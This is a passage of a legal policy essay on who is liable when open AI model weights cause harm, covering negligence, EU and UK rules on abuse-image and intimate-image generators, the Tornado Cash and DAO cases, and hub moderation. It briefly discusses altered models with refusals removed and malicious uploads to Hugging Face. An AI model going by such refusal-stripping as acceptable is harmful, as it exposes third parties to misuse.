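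The uploader's best defence is probably that other people had already published similar versions. If a hacker could have downloaded any of a hundred altered models, the victim may struggle to show that this upload made a difference. The other 99 uploaders could make the same argument, so courts have good reason to be sceptical of it. Ramakrishnan leaves open how far liability for enabling misuse should go, but considers it indefensible to say that developers should have none.

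### Whether open source deserves an exception

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that publishing something as open source does not protect the publisher from lawsuits. Many people assume otherwise, and Choi, a law professor, traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from claims by people they had injured. A volunteer who runs a red light while delivering free meals owes an injured pedestrian as much as a paid courier would. On this view, a publisher's generosity and the model's public benefits do not excuse a lack of care, and the dispute over which models count as open source does not affect who is liable.

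One objection to liability is that the publisher of a free model receives almost none of its benefits but would have to pay for the harm. A student whose model helps 10,000 people and injures one loses money if the injured person sues. This is a strong argument against strict liability, which would make the student pay however careful they had been. It is weaker against negligence, since a jury can weigh the benefits when deciding whether the release was reasonable. Choi's earlier paper, *AI Malpractice* (2024), is more vulnerable to the objection because it favoured strict liability for AI in the short term, with a later move to a professional standard or ordinary reasonable care. Strict liability may suit a company that can insure itself and raise its prices, but a student with a free model can do neither.

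Another objection is that responsibility belongs to whoever deploys the model. The policy paper *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* recommends regulating AI at deployment and holding the most directly responsible people accountable. That makes sense if a clinic installs release A without checking it, because the clinic knows its patients and can supervise the answers, but much less so for release C, where the person who deploys the model may be the criminal.

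Publishers might also rely on licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which supply the work "as is" and disclaim liability. A disclaimer may defeat a claim by someone who accepted the licence, but not one by a third party, such as a hospital patient who has never heard of the model. A waiver also does not usually protect a publisher who was reckless.

In the United States, the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields many people who volunteer for non-profit organisations from claims of ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence. It does not protect the student in release A, who acts for no organisation. How much it protects the volunteers in release B depends partly on their group's legal status.

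*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) suggests focusing on the people who build AI systems instead of on the technology. For an individual, that would mean examining the few decisions the person made, such as what data to use, what to test and whether to publish. The argument is convincing, but it only removes a defence and doesn't settle what care an unpaid publisher owes.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

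In the EU, negligence is mostly a matter of national law, but product liability has common rules. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

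The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its recitals add that uploading such software to an open repository does not in itself put it on the market. Supply counts as commercial if the supplier charges a price or requires personal data for purposes other than the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The student in release A is therefore outside the Directive. Bare weights may not count as software, because the recitals exclude mere information, and in that case the Directive probably doesn't cover them. If they do count, the exclusion for free software applies. A non-commercial licence is not open source, but using one would make little difference, since the Directive covers only products that reach the market through commercial activity.

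Responsibility instead passes to whoever builds the model into a commercial product. If a company puts the student's model in a health app and the app recommends a dangerous dose to a customer, the company is liable for the defect, even though it came from the student's weights and the download was free. This is sensible because the company chose the component, earned money from it and could have tested it. The customer could still try to sue the student under national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

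The exclusion ends when the publisher starts a business. A fine-tuner who sells subscriptions to a modified model could be liable as a manufacturer, because the Directive gives that role to anyone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it. Unless product-safety rules set a specific threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases the risk. Removing refusals could meet that test even though it uses far less compute than the AI Act's one-third criterion requires, but the argument would be weaker if the lab had foreseen the removal.

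The Directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property or personal data files. It does not cover a pensioner's savings lost to a fraudster, so even if release C were commercial, many victims would have no claim under it.

### The UK offences aimed at the model itself

Legislators have begun to criminalise some models directly, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anybody used one. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

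The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but section 72 had no start date at the end of July. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the offence will apply throughout the UK.

The definition of "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". A file of weights is information in electronic form, and so is an adapter that only works with somebody else's model. The offence doesn't require commercial activity, and Osborne Clarke (2026) confirms that it applies to individuals as well as companies.

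A person who possesses or supplies the model has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time has a separate defence. Neither defence covers making or adapting a model, but the prosecution must still show that the person made it for this use, and English courts generally presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind. An honest developer of a general image generator should therefore not be criminally liable, even if a criminal later misuses it.

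Merging models could cause more difficulty. Suppose a hobbyist averages the weights of two image models and publishes the result, unaware that someone had trained one of them on abuse images. The hobbyist did not adapt anything to make such images, but may still be supplying a model that someone else made for that purpose. The defence would depend on whether the hobbyist had reason to suspect this, so the name, description and reputation of the model trained on abuse images would all matter. It is safer not to merge models of unknown origin.

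The defences also cover police work, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, but not an independent researcher who downloads such a model to study it. However, the government planned a separate power to authorise organisations that test models.

A companion offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It is a crime to make, adapt or supply a generator of "purported intimate images", meaning realistic fakes of a person in an intimate state. The maximum sentence is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the publisher made or supplied the generator to produce such images, so prosecutors need not prove what the publisher intended.

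The publisher can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the generator without the consent of the person shown. An online service could check consent and block suspicious requests, but the publisher of an "undressing" model can do neither once someone has downloaded it. A court might well conclude that the only effective step was not to publish the weights.

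### Whether the EU ban reaches bare weights

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a similar ban to the AI Act. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the start date as 2 December 2026. Like the Act's other bans, the ban has no exemption for open-source systems.

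The ban applies to a supplier if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material. It also applies, even without bad intent, if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and generating such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) also explains.

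However, the ban covers "AI systems", and a file of weights is a model. The ban probably doesn't cover someone who publishes only weights, even if the model's only purpose is to undress people in photographs. It clearly covers someone who adds an interface and runs the model as a website.

A release that includes both weights and a ready-to-run program is harder to classify. The program makes it a system, but the ban applies to suppliers who place the system on the market or put it into service. A hobbyist's free upload may not be commercial enough to count as placing it on the market. Putting a system into service has no commercial test, but supplying it to other people counts only if they are "deployers", a term that excludes personal, non-professional users. A hobbyist who gives a complete undressing program to other hobbyists could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply, which seems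 a poor result for a rule meant to stop this kind of tool.

The recitals list data cleaning, refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards. They also allow for a supplier's distribution strategy, "such as open-source releases", when judging what corrective measures are reasonable. Data cleaning probably suits open models best, because a user can delete a filter from a downloaded program in minutes but cannot so easily restore images that the developer left out of training.

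The EU could close the gap by extending the ban to models whose intended purpose is to make such material. Unlike a general duty to foresee misuse, this would not burden people who publish ordinary image models. For now, the UK rule is much clearer for people who only publish weights. The recitals expressly preserve EU member states' ability to prosecute under their own criminal laws, provided nobody receives two criminal punishments for the same conduct.

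### The Roman Storm case

No publisher of general-purpose weights seems to have faced trial for what strangers did with them. The closest case is the American prosecution of Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency by pooling many users' funds and letting them withdraw to new addresses. Much of the service runs on "smart contracts", programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Some of these cannot be changed, so their authors cannot withdraw them, just as developers cannot recall published weights.

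According to the indictment, Tornado Cash laundered more than $1 billion, some of it for North Korean hackers. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the sanctions charge is that Storm kept operating the service after the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022.

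Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. At a hearing in April 2026, the judge signalled that a decision might take some time, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that in late August, with the motion still undecided, she postponed the retrial on the other two charges to 26 April 2027. Storm was also still awaiting sentencing at the last report. The conviction carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a group that lobbies for decentralised finance.

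The Fund, which supports Storm, has warned that the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code other people misuse (Crypto Valley Journal, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, 2026). That overstates the risk for people who publish weights. The jury convicted Storm of taking part in a business that moved money, and no American law requires a licence to publish a model. Prosecutors also relied on Storm's alleged conduct over several years, such as helping to run the website through which people used the service. Most publishers of weights do nothing comparable after the upload.

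The case does bear on people who do more than publish weights. If the uploader in release C also ran the altered model on a rented server, charged for access and ignored messages from police about customers using it for fraud, prosecutors could point to continuing conduct with knowledge of specific crimes, as they tried to do with Storm. The money-laundering and sanctions charges are more relevant here than the conviction because they concern responsibility for other people's crimes, but no jury has yet decided them.

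In a related dispute, the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that the immutable contracts, which nobody controls, were not "property" that the Treasury could sanction. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025. The criminal case continued because a person's conduct can be a crime whatever the legal status of the code. A bipartisan bill introduced in February 2026 would, if passed, protect people who write code from prosecution.

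### What the publisher must know or intend

General laws against helping criminals usually require more than knowing that some users will misbehave. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering their ordinary services to everyone while knowing that members of the Islamic State used them. By the same reasoning, the student in release A is not an accomplice to an unknown poisoner, but someone who altered a model for a particular gang could be an accomplice to its crimes.

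Britain has a lower threshold for hacking tools. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. The uploader in release C might be at risk if they advertised on the model's page that it would write attacks on request. The offence is awkward for security researchers, who also publish tools that criminals find useful, so prosecutors would need good evidence of what the uploader believed.

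The rules compare as follows, assuming that both releases are free language models and that nobody runs them as a service.

| Rule | State of mind required | Release A | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | None; carelessness is enough | Possible if careless testing led to injury | Possible, but causation is hard to prove |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Outside | Outside unless the uploader sells it |
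| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Purpose for making; knowledge or cause to suspect for supply | Outside | Outside, unless altered to help make such images |
| UK offence on fake intimate images | What a reasonable person would conclude about its use | Outside | Outside, unless altered to help make such images |
| EU ban on sexual-image tools | None for a foreseeable result without safeguards | Outside | Outside |
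| UK offence on hacking tools | Intention, or belief that hacking is likely | Outside | Possible |

The student therefore faces almost no risk of criminal liability. The realistic risk is a negligence claim, which careful testing would greatly help to defeat. Release C may be the most dangerous of the three examples, yet no offence in the table clearly covers it. The new offences deal with sexual images, where legislators could define a tool with hardly any legitimate use. A model that answers every request is harder to define as criminal, because security researchers and novelists also have reasons to want one.

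### Whether liability deters people who publish weights

A threat of damages has little effect on someone who cannot pay them. Even so, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such people better incentives than strict liability does. For example, suppose a student has $20,000, and an untested model has a 2% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Testing takes $300 worth of the student's time and halves the chance. Under strict liability, testing reduces the student's expected loss from $400 to $200, which is not enough to justify spending the time. Under negligence, if testing counts as reasonable care, it removes the full $400 expected loss, so the student has reason to test.

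| | Expected payment without testing | Expected payment with testing | Saving from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2% × $20,000 = $400 | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | $200 |
| Negligence | 2% × $20,000 = $400 | $0, because the student took care | $400 |

Testing prevents $10,000 of expected harm, but a self-interested student would skip it under strict liability to save $100, and would do it under negligence. If the student had only $2,000 in savings, the expected payment without testing would fall to $40, and the student would skip testing under either rule. The example also assumes that victims can always prove their case, which they often can't.

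Liability can also discourage the testing it is supposed to encourage. A registration duty limited to knowing changes could have the same effect. A student who records a fall in the model's refusal rate and publishes the weights anyway has created evidence for a future claimant. Failing to test may also be negligent, but a victim would find it harder to prove what the missing test would have shown. Because of this problem, Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and wants regulation before release as well. For individuals, legislators could reduce the problem by barring courts from treating an honest, published test result as an admission of fault.

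Criminal penalties work even against people with no money, but prosecutors first have to find them. A pseudonymous uploader may have given the hub only an e-mail address, and investigators can't trace that person unless the hub or an internet provider kept useful records. The effort might be worthwhile for a model built to produce child abuse images, but it is much less likely to be worthwhile for one of hundreds of altered language models.

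Borders add to the difficulty. The three founders of Tornado Cash worked on the same software, but their legal risks depended heavily on where they were. American authorities arrested Storm, who lived in the United States. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. He appealed. American prosecutors charged Roman Semenov, a Russian citizen, alongside Storm, but he was still at large when they announced the case.

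The UK's new offences apply to British nationals abroad, so a British uploader cannot avoid them by publishing from Spain. A foreigner abroad is much harder to prosecute, because another country will usually extradite someone only for conduct that is also a crime there.

The threat of liability is therefore greatest for people who publish under their real names, live where courts can reach them and have savings or a career to lose. The student in release A fits that description, as do most researchers. Deleting the model's page would not end the student's risk of liability, since a copy downloaded this year could injure somebody in 2030. The uploader in release C has much less to fear from a court, and even a successful prosecution would leave the altered model in circulation.

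## Who answers for a volunteer group

A hospital that wanted to sue over release B would first have to decide whom to name as defendants, because the thirty volunteers share a group name, a chat server and a hub account but never registered as an organization.

Courts have two established ways of treating such a group, as an unincorporated association or as a partnership. An unincorporated association is a set of people pursuing a common purpose without forming a legal entity, as many choirs and residents' groups do. A partnership is two or more people running a business together for profit, even if they have never thought of it as a partnership. The difference matters most for the members' savings, because partners generally owe all of the partnership's debts, whereas members of a non-profit association often owe compensation only for what they did themselves.

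American courts have recently applied both categories to cryptocurrency groups called decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members vote with tokens that anyone can buy. Like the volunteers in release B, the members are often strangers in several countries who work together online.

### How a regulator found a defendant in Ooki DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a company that ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. In August 2021 the company handed control of the software to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later renamed Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading in the United States, alleged that the founders thought the transfer would put the platform beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the CFTC sued the DAO itself for running an unregistered exchange.

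Ooki DAO had no address and no officers, so the CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat box and discussion forum on its website. Four outside parties, including two investment firms, told the court that a DAO was a technology and that suing it was like suing the internet.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), Judge William Orrick of the federal district court in San Francisco treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. Under California law, such an association needs two or more people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether or not they seek a profit. They must also act under a common name in circumstances where fairness requires a court to recognise the group. Orrick found that the token holders had consented by holding tokens that let them vote, and that their common purpose was to govern the DAO. He thought even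 holders who never voted seemed to be members. He found that fairness favoured recognising the group because the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

The judge also accepted service of the lawsuit through a chat box, partly because a post on the forum soon acknowledged the suit. As a precaution, he had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

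Nobody appeared to defend the group, so in the default judgment of June 2023 Orrick took the CFTC's factual allegations as true. He fined the DAO $643,542 for three violations, banned further ones and ordered the website taken down. He did not decide what any individual token holder owed. The founders had already settled their own case for $250,000, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*.

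Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out that a default judgment is a weak precedent. It also suggests that nobody came forward to defend the case because doing so would have tied them to the group. Thirty volunteers would face the same problem, since all of them might benefit from a defence but each would prefer that somebody else put their name on it.

### Accidental partners in Samuels v. Lido DAO

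Lido DAO runs a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency, earns rewards on it and keeps 5% of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of its tokens in 2023, lost money and sued Lido, arguing that it should have registered the tokens as securities. Two of the three founders lived abroad and nobody seemed to know where the third was. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens, on the theory that they were Lido's partners.

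In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court let most of the case go ahead. California law recognises a partnership when people carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership", even without a written contract or an explicit agreement to share profits.

Chhabria decided which firms to keep in the case by looking at whether they had taken part in running Lido. Paradigm had reportedly guided its development, Andreessen Horowitz had said it would participate in governance, and Dragonfly had voted to sell itself more tokens. He dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens and that Lido called it a partner. Chhabria ruled before seeing any evidence, so he decided only that Samuels's case could proceed. He thought the true partnership might be narrower,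 perhaps only the founders, or broader.

The case also showed how hard it is for an informal group to be represented in court. A forum post, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO* (2024), explained to token holders that no legal document gave Lido a way to appoint a representative. They voted to pay a separate company, Dolphin CL, up to 200,000 DAI (a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar) to ask the court to dismiss the case. Chhabria doubted that Dolphin had a right to appear, since it seemed to disclaim any connection with Lido. He considered its arguments only because Samuels did not object, and then rejected them.

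Liability of this kind can also arise outside securities law. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes a 2023 case brought by customers of bZx DAO, later renamed Ooki, who had lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack. A California court let their negligence claim proceed against people who allegedly held the DAO's tokens, because those people might be partners.

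Partners are usually jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can collect the whole debt from any one of them. If a court awarded $300,000 against thirty partners, the hospital could collect all of it from a volunteer who owns a house. That volunteer could then demand $10,000 from each of the others, but if only five could be found, the volunteer would still be $250,000 out of pocket.

### Whom a claimant could name in release B

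The volunteers probably aren't partners, because they publish a free model and have no business. That could change if they charged for access to a hosted version and shared the proceeds. They fit California's definition of an unincorporated association much better, since they agreed to build a model together and published it under a common name. Hundreds of people may have joined the chat server just to read along. Those people would have a good argument that they aren't members, because joining a server, unlike holding a token, doesn't give them a vote.

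Naming the association as a defendant would not help the hospital much, because the association has no money. Ooki had a treasury and a website that its business depended on, whereas release B's group has only a page on a hub, and removing that page would not stop people from using the copies already downloaded.

The hospital would therefore look for individuals to hold liable. In California, members of a non-profit association are not liable for its debts merely because they belong, but they remain liable for their own carelessness. Other legal systems also focus on the person who acted, so a volunteer's liability depends on their role. In England an unincorporated association is not a legal person, and in Germany someone who signs a contract in such a group's name is personally liable under it.

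| Person | Part in release B | Authority to speak for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who ran the training | Chose the method and probably saw the test results | None, unless the others agreed |
| Volunteer who arranged the computing | Accepted the sponsor's terms, perhaps in their own name | The sponsor may have assumed it |
| Volunteer who uploaded the weights | Published the model, so is the likeliest target of a negligence claim | None formally, but controls the account |
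| Volunteer who cleaned some of the data | Small, unless a careless mistake there caused the harm | None |
| Sponsor | Supplied chips but did not direct the work | None |

The sponsor has the most money, so a claimant would want to include it. A sponsor that only lent chips resembles Robot Ventures, which had invested but was not alleged to have a say in decisions. If the sponsor's staff helped decide when to publish, the sponsor would look more like Paradigm.

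American members might have some protection under the Volunteer Protection Act, which covers not-for-profit organisations run for public benefit as well as registered charities. The Act does not expressly require incorporation, but the volunteers would have to persuade a judge that a chat group was a not-for-profit organisation of this kind.

The group could remove much of the confusion by writing one page before release that lists the members, describes how they decide whether to publish, and names one person to receive complaints and legal papers and another who also holds the account password. The page would also help the European Commission identify the coordinator, whom it usually treats as the provider. But the named person becomes the easiest one to sue, so a sensible volunteer might refuse without some protection from claimants. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated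 as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recommends that DAOs solve this problem by forming a proper legal entity.

### The steward in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts most duties on the manufacturers of digital products. It also creates a role with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for bodies that support open-source projects without selling them.

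OSADL, an industry association for open-source software, quotes the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a steward in *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose includes giving sustained, systematic support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use, and that ensures those products remain viable. The support can include hosting the code or steering development. The Act's recitals count certain foundations as stewards, along with other bodies that develop and publish open-source software in a business context.

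The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting of them. The steward must also cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that it is involved in development, report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can order a steward to correct its failings but cannot fine it, whereas they can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

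The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source products that are not under their responsibility. Its recitals add that regular releases or money from manufacturers do not by themselves make a project commercial. A similar sentence about AI models would remove much of the doubt about whether release B is commercial under the AI Act.

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026. Most of the Act, including the article on stewards, applies from 11 December 2027. The Commission published guidance in July 2026 (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but it did not clarify whether a body that gives only incidental support can become a steward by accident. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* records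 this complaint.

Only a legal person can be a steward, so neither the student nor the group in release B qualifies. Leading a project does not make someone its steward, and *OSS and the CRA* (2025), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, predicts that many projects will have none. The Act still works without a steward because manufacturers must check any open-source component they build into a product. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainers and fix it, whether or not the project has a steward.

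### Whether stewards could work for AI models

A legislator could copy much of this for open-weight models. A model steward would be a legal person that supports a group's models over several years, keeps a written safety policy, receives reports of harm and answers the regulator's questions. It would not pay fines for its mistakes, and individual contributors would have no duties. A university, a foundation or a non-profit started by the volunteers could take the role.

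The Cyber Resilience Act would need to change to suit open-weight models. It assumes that maintainers can patch software after release and that careful users will install the patch. Some people will keep the old version of a model because they want the fault, so a steward's main duties would have to come before release.

The Act's fallback, the manufacturer's duty to check components, would also be weaker, because no one has the manufacturer's role when a criminal downloads a model for private use.

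Finally, the definition would need a clear limit on which sponsors it covers. Release B's sponsor lent 64 chips for eight weeks. That is hardly sustained support, but if the rule were unclear, a sponsor's lawyer might advise against lending chips at all. The rule could exclude anyone who only supplies computing power and has no say over what the group trains or publishes.

Without fines, a steward that ignored its policy would risk little beyond a corrective order and bad publicity. This weaker enforcement is a reasonable concession to get a foundation to volunteer, since the foundation would otherwise take on a new legal risk for no income.

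### Fiscal sponsors and foundations

A group can also use the legal status of a fiscal sponsor, an existing non-profit that holds a project's money and signs contracts for it, usually in return for a percentage of the project's income. Software Freedom Conservancy and NumFOCUS do this for open-source software. In the closest arrangement, the project becomes legally part of the sponsor, which has the authority to speak for it. In a looser one, the sponsor only passes on grants, and the project remains a separate group with the same problems as before.

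In theory, the fuller arrangement would suit release B well. The non-profit would sign the agreement for computing time, own the hub account and answer letters after the volunteers had moved on. It could also refuse to publish a model that failed its tests, which would give the group something close to the separate approval that management standards expect.

But a sponsor that takes 10% of a project's income would earn nothing from a group that gives its model away and runs on donated computing time. It would also become the obvious defendant in lawsuits over a model that it did not train and could not withdraw. A careful sponsor would either decline or insist on a fee and on tests before release. Someone would have to pay for both, perhaps the company that donates the computing time.

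Starting an organization costs less than many volunteers may expect. In France, two people can register a non-profit association online for free. In the United States, a small non-profit pays at most a few hundred dollars in filing fees, though it must also spend time on annual paperwork. It is harder to keep filing accounts and answering e-mail after the members lose interest.

Incorporating a volunteer group generally shields its members from the group's debts, although each remains liable for their own negligence. It does less for anyone the group injures. If the new body has $500 in the bank, a hospital harmed by its model can sue it but will recover almost nothing from it, unless a regulator or sponsor requires the body to carry insurance.

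### What real groups did

A group can train a very large model without incorporating. BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers that ran from 2021 to 2022, described itself as neither a consortium nor an incorporated entity. It produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Training BLOOM took nearly 4 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, about two and a half times as much as release B.

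The workshop could operate without a body of its own because other institutions supported it. Hugging Face coordinated the work and employed some of the main engineers, and French public research bodies gave about €3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Under the Commission's current guidelines, Hugging Face would be the natural choice as coordinator. The participants also prepared rules for themselves, including an ethical charter and a responsible-use licence, before they published the weights. Release B also has a sponsor, but no one in a role comparable to Hugging Face's.

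EleutherAI began much more like release B. Two volunteers led the work on GPT-J, its 2021 model, using computing time from Google. In early 2023 the group became a non-profit institute, backed by companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face. It could then employ people and sign grant agreements in its own name.

Incorporation gave EleutherAI a lasting point of contact and staff for longer projects. In 2025 its researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models on data they had filtered to remove dangerous biological material. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on that material. A chat group would have struggled to run such a study. But GPT-J and its derivative GPT-4chan had spread before EleutherAI incorporated, and incorporating could not undo those releases.

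Training networks divide the work among machines owned by many different people. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 chips at a time from 30 independent contributors on three continents. Each group of chips held a full copy of the model, trained it separately for a while, and then averaged its changes with those of the other groups. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

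No single contributor controlled that run, but Prime Intellect was clearly responsible for it because it wrote the software, organised the run and published the result. If no company were behind the network, a regulator would probably look first for whoever wrote the software or chose the data.

| Model | Who led the training | Who supplied the computing | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
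| BLOOM | BigScience, coordinated by Hugging Face | French public bodies | Hugging Face |
| GPT-J | Two EleutherAI volunteers | Google | The two volunteers, and a non-profit since 2023 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 30 contributors | Prime Intellect |
| Release B | Some of thirty volunteers | A sponsor | Nobody with clear authority |

Newer designs could make it harder to tell who is responsible for a model. Pluralis, a start-up, is developing networks in which each machine holds only part of the weights, so no participant ever has the complete model. Such a model is not open-weight, because nobody can download it, and people would use it by sending requests through the network. If enough participants left, it would stop working. The group could therefore shut the model down, which publishers of open weights cannot do after release, but many strangers would have to act together.

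Some networks also plan to reward contributors with tokens. A network that sold access to its model, shared the income and let token holders vote on its plans would closely resemble Lido. Someone who lent the network a graphics card and voted regularly could then unknowingly be a partner, liable for far more than the card is worth.

### Whether the law should require a body

A government could require every group that publishes a model to form a legal entity or find an existing one. The clearest warning against this is Ooki, whose founders already had a company and gave it up. The CFTC said they did so to escape the duties that came with it. A volunteer group could drop its legal entity more easily, since it has no customers or bank account to move. Its members could publish under a new pseudonym or stop publishing.

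Nobody seems to have measured how often groups of model builders give up or go anonymous. Unlike the Ooki founders, unpaid volunteers have no business to preserve, so they may be more likely to give up than to hide. That would be a real loss if the group was publishing useful, carefully documented models. Anonymity would be worse for safety, because the group might keep publishing without the named contacts and outside reviewers it had before.

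The benefits of a compulsory body are modest compared with those costs. It would give a regulator someone to write to and could keep records for years, but it could not retrieve the weights and might have no money to compensate victims. The requirement is hard to justify for five friends who merge models at weekends. It makes more sense for a group that trains a model on the scale of release B, because a few hundred dollars in fees is small compared with roughly $175,000 of computing.

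Such a rule could practically apply to whoever sponsors a group's computing. Public supercomputer centres already tend to allocate time to a named researcher at an institution. A law could require any sponsor giving a group more than, say, 10^23 FLOP to obtain the name of a legal body, or of one person who agrees to act for the group. The requirement would apply before training, when a sponsor's refusal still has an effect, and would not affect small groups. Volunteers could avoid it by pooling their own machines, although training at the scale of release B would take many volunteers.

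For smaller groups, an incentive to form a legal entity would probably work better than a requirement. The AI Act exposes a volunteer who counts as a provider to a fine of up to €15 million, while the Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software stewards from fines. If the EU gave the same exemption to any registered non-profit that tests its models and keeps a safety policy, a cautious group would have a reason to form one.

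## What hosting services can control

People who publish model weights without a company behind them usually put the files on a company's website. One such company, Hugging Face, has staff, lawyers and written rules, and it can take a model offline without knowing who uploaded it. If a regulator can't find the person who uploaded release C, or anyone with authority to speak for release B, it can at least write to the hosting company.

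### What a hub can do at each stage

A hub can check who is opening an account. Hugging Face began verifying the profiles of large companies in 2022, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository*. A scan of the site found accounts impersonating Facebook, Visa and SpaceX. A model falsely attributed to the genetic-testing company 23andMe contained code that searched for cloud-computing passwords, and thousands of people downloaded it.

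Verified profiles make it harder to impersonate a company, but they don't help the hub identify hobbyists. Hugging Face could require identity documents from every user, but that would drive away people with good reasons for using a pseudonym. It could instead require them only from people who upload altered versions of the most capable models, which would exempt nearly all users.

Hosting services can scan files once they are uploaded. Hugging Face has scanned uploads for malicious code since 2021. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher checked all 3.27 million public models on the site on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them.

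Missing refusals are harder to detect, because the hub has to run the model and read its answers. The hub gains about 2,500 models a day. If sending 500 harmful requests to each new model cost one dollar on average, the total would be about $900,000 a year, which Hugging Face could probably afford. But the results would be hard to interpret, because many models only classify images or transcribe speech, and others never learned to refuse anything. Comparing a derivative's answers with its parent's works better, and the hub usually has the weights of both.

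Hugging Face encourages uploaders to name the parent model, the training data and the licence, but many leave these out. It could refuse uploads that omit them. Where it hosts both models, it could also check a declared parent by comparing their weights, since a lightly altered model closely resembles the original. It has no similar way to check claims about training data.

Publishers on Hugging Face can gate a model, requiring users to accept conditions or wait for approval before downloading it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a lighter measure for adult material, a "not-for-all-audiences" tag that puts a warning page in front of the model. Anyone can propose the tag, but the model's owner has to accept it, so an uploader can avoid the warning by ignoring the proposal.

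The hub can also make a model harder to find. Hugging Face reserves the right to do this, according to *Hugging Face may unrank Content* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Unranking affects people who browse popular models more than those who have a link or search for "uncensored".

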